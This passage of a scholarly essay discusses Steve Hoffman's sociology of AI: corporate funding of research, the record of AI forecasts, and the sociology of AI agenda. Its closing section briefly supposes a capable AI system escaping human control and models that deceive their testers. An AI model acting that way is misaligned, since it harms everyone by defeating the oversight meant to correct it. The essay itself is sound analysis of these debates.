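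Companies also pay for research that does get published. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10 percent of the papers, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51 percent. Industry's true share is probably higher, because authors sometimes forget to acknowledge a funder and may not mention free computing time.

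On these figures, company money makes this research only slightly narrower. Industry-funded papers directed 77 percent of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, against 75 percent for papers with other funding and 72 percent for papers with none. The work they cited was on average 4.79 years old, against 4.92 and 5.03 years for the other two groups, respectively. Gnewuch and colleagues emphasise that industry-funded papers disproportionately cite one another, but by their own measure this tendency is even stronger within each of the other two groups. These figures do not test Hoffman's finding directly, because a list of references does not show whether a laboratory stayed with a problem or dropped it when a sponsor left.

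Hoffman attributes the thin and erratic programme to the Clever Minds Lab's need to keep finding new sponsors, an explanation that does not fit the largest companies well either. A company that pays for its own research can pursue one line for years, as the agency-funded laboratory did, so its more likely fault is myopia. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* supports this reading by attributing AI's narrow focus on scale partly to the field's consolidation around outside interests. AI safety research is another example of consistent work that neglects some problems. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, corporate researchers concentrate on work that precedes a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and pay less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Myopia does little harm while the chosen direction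 keeps producing results, as scaling has, but it becomes serious if the important problems lie elsewhere.

University laboratories that depend on short commercial contracts still face the conditions Hoffman described. Researchers in many other laboratories now resemble Kleinman's plant pathologists. An academic who has never taken company money may still write programs in PyTorch, a software library that Meta created, and test ideas on models that companies trained. Funding acknowledgements would not show this dependence.

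Companies can also influence a field by doing part of its research. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where a company can choose problems and release a large body of results around which mathematicians then organise their work. In October 2026 the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence warned that companies could restrict the mathematical community's agency by designating the researchers who interpret AI results, and could encourage the community to align with company priorities. By contrast, sponsors could influence the Clever Minds Lab's choice of problems only after the lab had sought them out. Company funding can also leave researchers more independence. For example, a contribution to the Simons Foundation funds independently administered work on AI-generated results, in which academics can decide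 which results deserve their time.

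## AI predictions and the call for a sociology of AI

Researchers seeking funding have a reason to promise a lot, because sponsors pay for what they expect a project to achieve. Hoffman discussed AI's record of such promises in "AI's Prediction Problem", an essay he published in July 2017 on Backchannels, the blog of the Society for Social Studies of Science. Klassen (2017) introduced the essay to readers at the University of Toronto in *Professor Steve Hoffman reflects on predictions for Artificial Intelligence*.

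AI was then attracting money from Google, Elon Musk and the Chinese government, and cities including Toronto were competing to become centres for it. The program AlphaGo had beaten world-class players of the board game Go. Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking worried that superintelligent machines might treat humanity as an obstacle. Hoffman saw a "familiar formula" in which AI swings between promises to automate drudgery and "warnings of Promethean punishment for playing the gods".

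He traces the formula to long before computers. In Greek myth, Hephaestus built humans in his metal workshop with the help of golden assistants. Karel Čapek's play about a rebellion of mass-produced factory slaves popularized the word "robot", which derives from an Old Church Slavonic word for servitude. Hoffman thinks social and political elites have used such figures to work through questions of morality and domination. On this reading, stories about rebellious machines are partly about masters and servants, and people can tell them whether or not anyone knows how to build the machines.

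The modern field took its name from the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956. The proposal was based on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Hoffman argues that overconfident prediction became a habit in the work that followed. In 1966, for example, Marvin Minsky, a workshop attendee and co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, received a summer grant to hire a first-year undergraduate, Gerald Sussman, to solve robot vision. Sussman missed the deadline, and vision remained one of the hardest problems in AI for four decades.

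The vision researcher Berthold Horn once begged a colleague to stop telling reporters that robots would be cleaning their houses within five years. The colleague replied that it didn't matter, because the predicted dates all fell after the colleague's retirement. Other roboticists were also impatient with such predictions. In September 2017, two months after Hoffman's essay, Brooks (2017) complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly.

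### The forecasting record

Hoffman's most systematic evidence is a database of more than 250 predictions, which he credits to researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected the predictions. Armstrong, who worked at Oxford, analysed them with Sotala in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Experts often disagreed by fifty years.

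Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just before they die. Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 fell within five years of it. The second joke, that AI is always about twenty years away, had more support, since 34 of the 95 predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. As Horn's colleague had noticed, that distance is near enough to make the work look important and far enough away that the forecaster may never have to answer for the prediction.

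The paper's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet mistake. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed and explained that the flawed conclusion got into the paper because of a misunderstanding about what the coded data meant. Both posts appeared a year before Hoffman's essay. The correction removes the evidence that expertise made no difference, but the forecasts remain unreliable because they contradict one another and 15 of the dates had already passed.

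Later accounts have also exaggerated the early hype. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, found plenty of real overconfidence between 1956 and 1973. In 1957, for instance, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. But in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 percent expected human-level AI to take more than 50 years. Minsky denied having told *Life* magazine that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

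According to Muehlhauser, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. The 1980s boom was mainly about expert systems, the narrow commercial programs whose collapse shaped the laboratories Hoffman observed. Hoffman's claim of a lasting tendency toward overconfidence therefore fits some of the field's founders and its publicity better than it fits most researchers.

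### What a bad record implies

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI. This applies to forecasts that AI is a century away as well as to forecasts that it will arrive within ten years.

Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so a forecast could have been proven wrong by then only if it was too early. The fact that the failed forecasts were all too early is therefore not a good reason to expect AI later than experts say. Hoffman's anecdotes have the same bias, since the missed deadlines of 1966 were easy to find in 2017 and overly cautious forecasts were not.

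The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once wrote that, for all he knew, human-level AI might take thousands of years. In *On being wrong about AI*, he recalls thinking that this was already a radically uncertain position. In hindsight, he thinks he was wrong to place the burden of proof only on people who predicted dramatic change. He concludes that ignorance about the future is no reason to assume that things will stay roughly as they are.

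The timing of some kinds of progress is also harder to predict. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which takes labour and money and is fairly easy to schedule, from progress by insight, which is not. Their example of insight was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. They thought its age suggested that a solution was probably not imminent, but that any forecast would need much wider margins of error than a forecast of grind. If AI depends on insights, forecasting it is harder still, because forecasters do not know which insights are missing.

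AI's long history of disappointment is also weak evidence of when it will succeed. In October 2017 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear. In a forum discussion of the essay, one reader replied that AI had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Both can be true, because a technology can be falsely announced for decades and then arrive quickly. Something like this happened with computer vision. Sussman failed to solve it in 1966, but by the time Engdahl visited a vision laboratory, researchers there were generating animations.

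Forecasting errors have even less bearing on how dangerous AI is. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish predictions of dates from scenarios, which are predictions of what will happen if some condition is met, and from general claims about how AI systems will behave. Their 95 data points are all dates. Warnings about superintelligence are mostly conditional: if someone builds a machine much more capable than people, it may pursue its goals at people's expense. A string of wrong dates shows that nobody has built such a machine yet, but it isn't evidence about how one would behave.

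Hoffman's history of golden assistants and rebellious robots has a similar limit. It helps explain why such warnings find an audience, but an ancient fear can still be correct, as with floods, which appear in ancient myths and still threaten river towns. His phrase "doomsayer futurists" encourages readers to dismiss a fear because it is familiar. His research on disaster managers suggests the opposite, since their job is to prepare for events whose timing nobody can predict.

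### A sociology of AI

In 2021 Hoffman and seven other sociologists called for research on how AI was already affecting people. They set out an agenda in *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Socius*, and reviewed two areas in which sociologists had already contributed to the study of AI and inequality. Kelly Joyce of Drexel University was the lead author, and the other co-authors were Laurel Smith-Doerr, Sharla Alegria, Susan Bell, Taylor Cruz, Safiya Umoja Noble and Benjamin Shestakofsky.

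The first is the politics of algorithms, data and code. Storz (2021) quotes Joyce and Bell to explain this in *The future of artificial intelligence requires the guidance of sociology*. A programmer may treat ZIP codes, the American postal codes, as neutral facts about where people live, but because of segregation they often also carry information about race and class. A program trained on them can learn to treat Black and white people differently even without data on anyone's race. The article mentions an algorithm that recommended less health care for Black patients than for white patients with the same conditions.

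A program can predict accurately without representing causes, although Joyce says that AI systems accept correlations as causation. The harm often begins when an institution acts on the prediction. Suppose that poorer patients do worse after a certain treatment because they cannot take time off work to recover. A program could predict this correctly from their records. If a hospital then offered them the treatment less often, they would get less care because they lacked sick leave, and a more accurate program would only make the hospital more confident in its decision.

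The second area, the social shaping of AI in practice, covers how people and organisations design and use AI systems. Hoffman's laboratory studies belong here, as does the article's point that funding sources and institutional settings strongly influence how AI develops.

Joyce and colleagues think other disciplines often have a thin understanding of the social and favour interventions aimed at individuals. Joyce gives the example of the technology industry, which tends to treat inequality as a matter of personal bias that better sensitivity training can correct. The sociologists instead emphasise social structure and intersectional inequalities, in which disadvantages of race, class and gender combine.

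Hoffman's fieldwork contains a good case for the structural view. Deborah already saw why Tutor Model should work in poorer schools, but the Deep Reasoning Group dropped it anyway, so more awareness on her part would have changed nothing. (More awareness on Derek's part might have, so the individual approach is not entirely beside the point.)

The article calls on sociologists to analyse when and how AI systems make inequalities more durable, and to take a leading role in imagining and shaping the future of AI. The first task plainly suits their training, but the second needs more argument, because finding an inequality in a data set does not settle what to do about it. An engineer who learns that ZIP codes reveal race might delete them, but a clinic might need them to send help to poor districts. Sociologists can explain what is at stake in that choice, though the engineer and the clinic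 will know things about it that sociologists do not.

In August 2022 the same eight authors, this time with Hoffman as first author, published *Five Big Ideas About AI* (Hoffman, Joyce and colleagues, 2022) in *Contexts*, the magazine in which he had explained academic capitalism ten years earlier. They start from the "massive investments" that had revived debate about how AI affects the way people live, learn and work. They credit recent critical sociology with turning that debate toward structural and intersectional inequalities, and offer five ideas to explain what is distinctive about the new field. ChatGPT appeared three months later, and many more sociologists took an interest.

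### What followed

*Socius* published a special collection in 2024, edited by Joyce and Cruz. ASA SKAT's *New Special Collection* (2024), an announcement by the science, knowledge and technology section of the American Sociological Association, shows that the sociology of AI had spread to health, work, identity and policy. In the collection, for example, Mira Vale writes about the ethics of AI in digital psychiatry, and Thomas Davidson writes about generative AI as a tool for sociologists. Crystal Peoples, Paige Knudsen and Melany Fuentes compare the output of two facial recognition services with images coded by hand.

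In their editors' introduction, *A Sociology of Artificial Intelligence*, Joyce and Cruz ask sociologists to analyse hype and adoption critically, to study how AI and social life shape each other, and to identify structural changes that would make AI more equitable. They also call for new methods for studying AI platforms that are spread across many places. Hoffman could learn a great deal by walking between two laboratories a few doors apart, but a researcher who wants to understand a commercial model today may have to follow it through a developer, its contractors and thousands of customers, most of whom have no reason to let an ethnographer in.

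Hoffman wrote about hype in 2017, and the study of hype has since become a specialty. In *Can't stop the hype*, Kotliar (2025) distinguishes five types of AI hype and offers six rules of thumb for investigating them, on the grounds that hype has effects whether or not it is accurate. According to a later post for 4S, the society that published Hoffman's essay, a "sociology of expectations" has existed for over 20 years. Its researchers study how collective excitement about an innovation attracts resources and creates pressure to act quickly.

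Some critics of AI now think their colleagues rely too much on the word "hype". Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, call it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening, and point to an unfolding crisis in employment and to people who lost visas after AI tools flagged their speech. This is a fair warning for anyone who reads Hoffman's 2017 essay as a complete account of AI, because people can lose their jobs to an AI system whether or not it works as advertised.

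Hoffman's co-author Shestakofsky has continued related work with Devika Narayan. Omnia's *The Social Structures That Shape AI* describes their four themes for making sense of AI, the first of which is to follow the money. The sociologist Mona Sloane, whose book *Predicted* came out in May 2026, studies the forecasts that AI systems make about people, whereas Hoffman wrote about people's forecasts of AI. In University of California Press' *AI’s Vision for Society*, Sloane argues that the industry has an unspoken vision in which prediction becomes an organising principle of society.

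Garzonio (2026) reviewed position papers and special issues on generative AI from across the social sciences and found the literature fragmented, with no shared framework yet. The University of Oxford's *National context shapes AI’s transformation of sociology* reports on a comparison of China and the United States, which found that AI has affected the discipline differently in each country.

### Safety and equity

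In an article from the collection, Law and McCall (2024) connect this work to the debate over AI safety by comparing two approaches to governing AI, one based on safety and the other on equity. Roughly, the first is about whether a system will cause harm, and the second is about who benefits from it and who bears the burdens. They argue that the safety-based approach predominates and is inadequate, and they want sociologists to study how public governance of AI could advance equity in American society.

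Others object more specifically to talk of extinction. Princeton University's *Are we having the wrong AI nightmares?* argues that utopian hype and existential risk dominate public discussion, while more concrete dangers get too little attention. Its examples are ordinary ways of establishing trust that generative AI can break. An employer can no longer take a well-tailored cover letter as a sign of real interest, and a defendant may struggle to use a video as an alibi. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna told KQED, a public broadcaster, that AI's boosters and its doomers are two sides of the same coin. Hoffman expressed an earlier version of this idea in 2017, when he paired promises with warnings.

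People who work on catastrophic risk can reply that distributing AI's benefits fairly requires humans to still control the systems that produce them. If a very capable system escaped control, it could permanently harm everyone, and no later policy could compensate the victims. They can also argue that present harms do not make future ones less likely, and that some measures address both. For example, an outside auditor with access to a model can test it for discrimination and for signs that it deceives its testers.

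The two approaches sometimes conflict. A developer that restricts a powerful model to a few vetted organisations makes misuse harder but also gives those organisations an advantage over everyone else. Whether the restriction is justified depends largely on how likely the worst outcomes are. Sociologists who doubt those outcomes cannot settle the matter by citing failed predictions, for the reasons that weaken Hoffman's essay, nor can safety researchers settle it by describing how bad the outcomes would be.

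Sociology may still be useful to people concerned with AI safety. Chen and Metcalf (2026) note in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* that policy documents increasingly use the word "sociotechnical" for the view that society and technology can't be understood separately. That view applies to catastrophic risks too. An off switch protects people only if someone is willing to press it, and the person in charge of a profitable system may have strong reasons to wait. Hoffman's studies of how laboratories respond to their funders concern this kind of pressure.

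Hoffman was not an author of Law and McCall's article, so their judgment of the safety-based approach is not necessarily his. He does not appear to have written directly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. His clearest comment on extreme risk is the 2017 essay, which is more about the people who issue the warnings than about the machines.

His University of Toronto Mississauga profile also says that he continues to write and think about how the "real fictions" of AI shape social and political institutions. The profile does not define the phrase, but his earlier work on boxers and emergency planners suggests a meaning. Both groups act on simplified versions of events that have not happened, and their actions have real results. Forecasts of superintelligence would also be real fictions in this sense, because investors and governments act on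 them before anyone can know whether they are correct.
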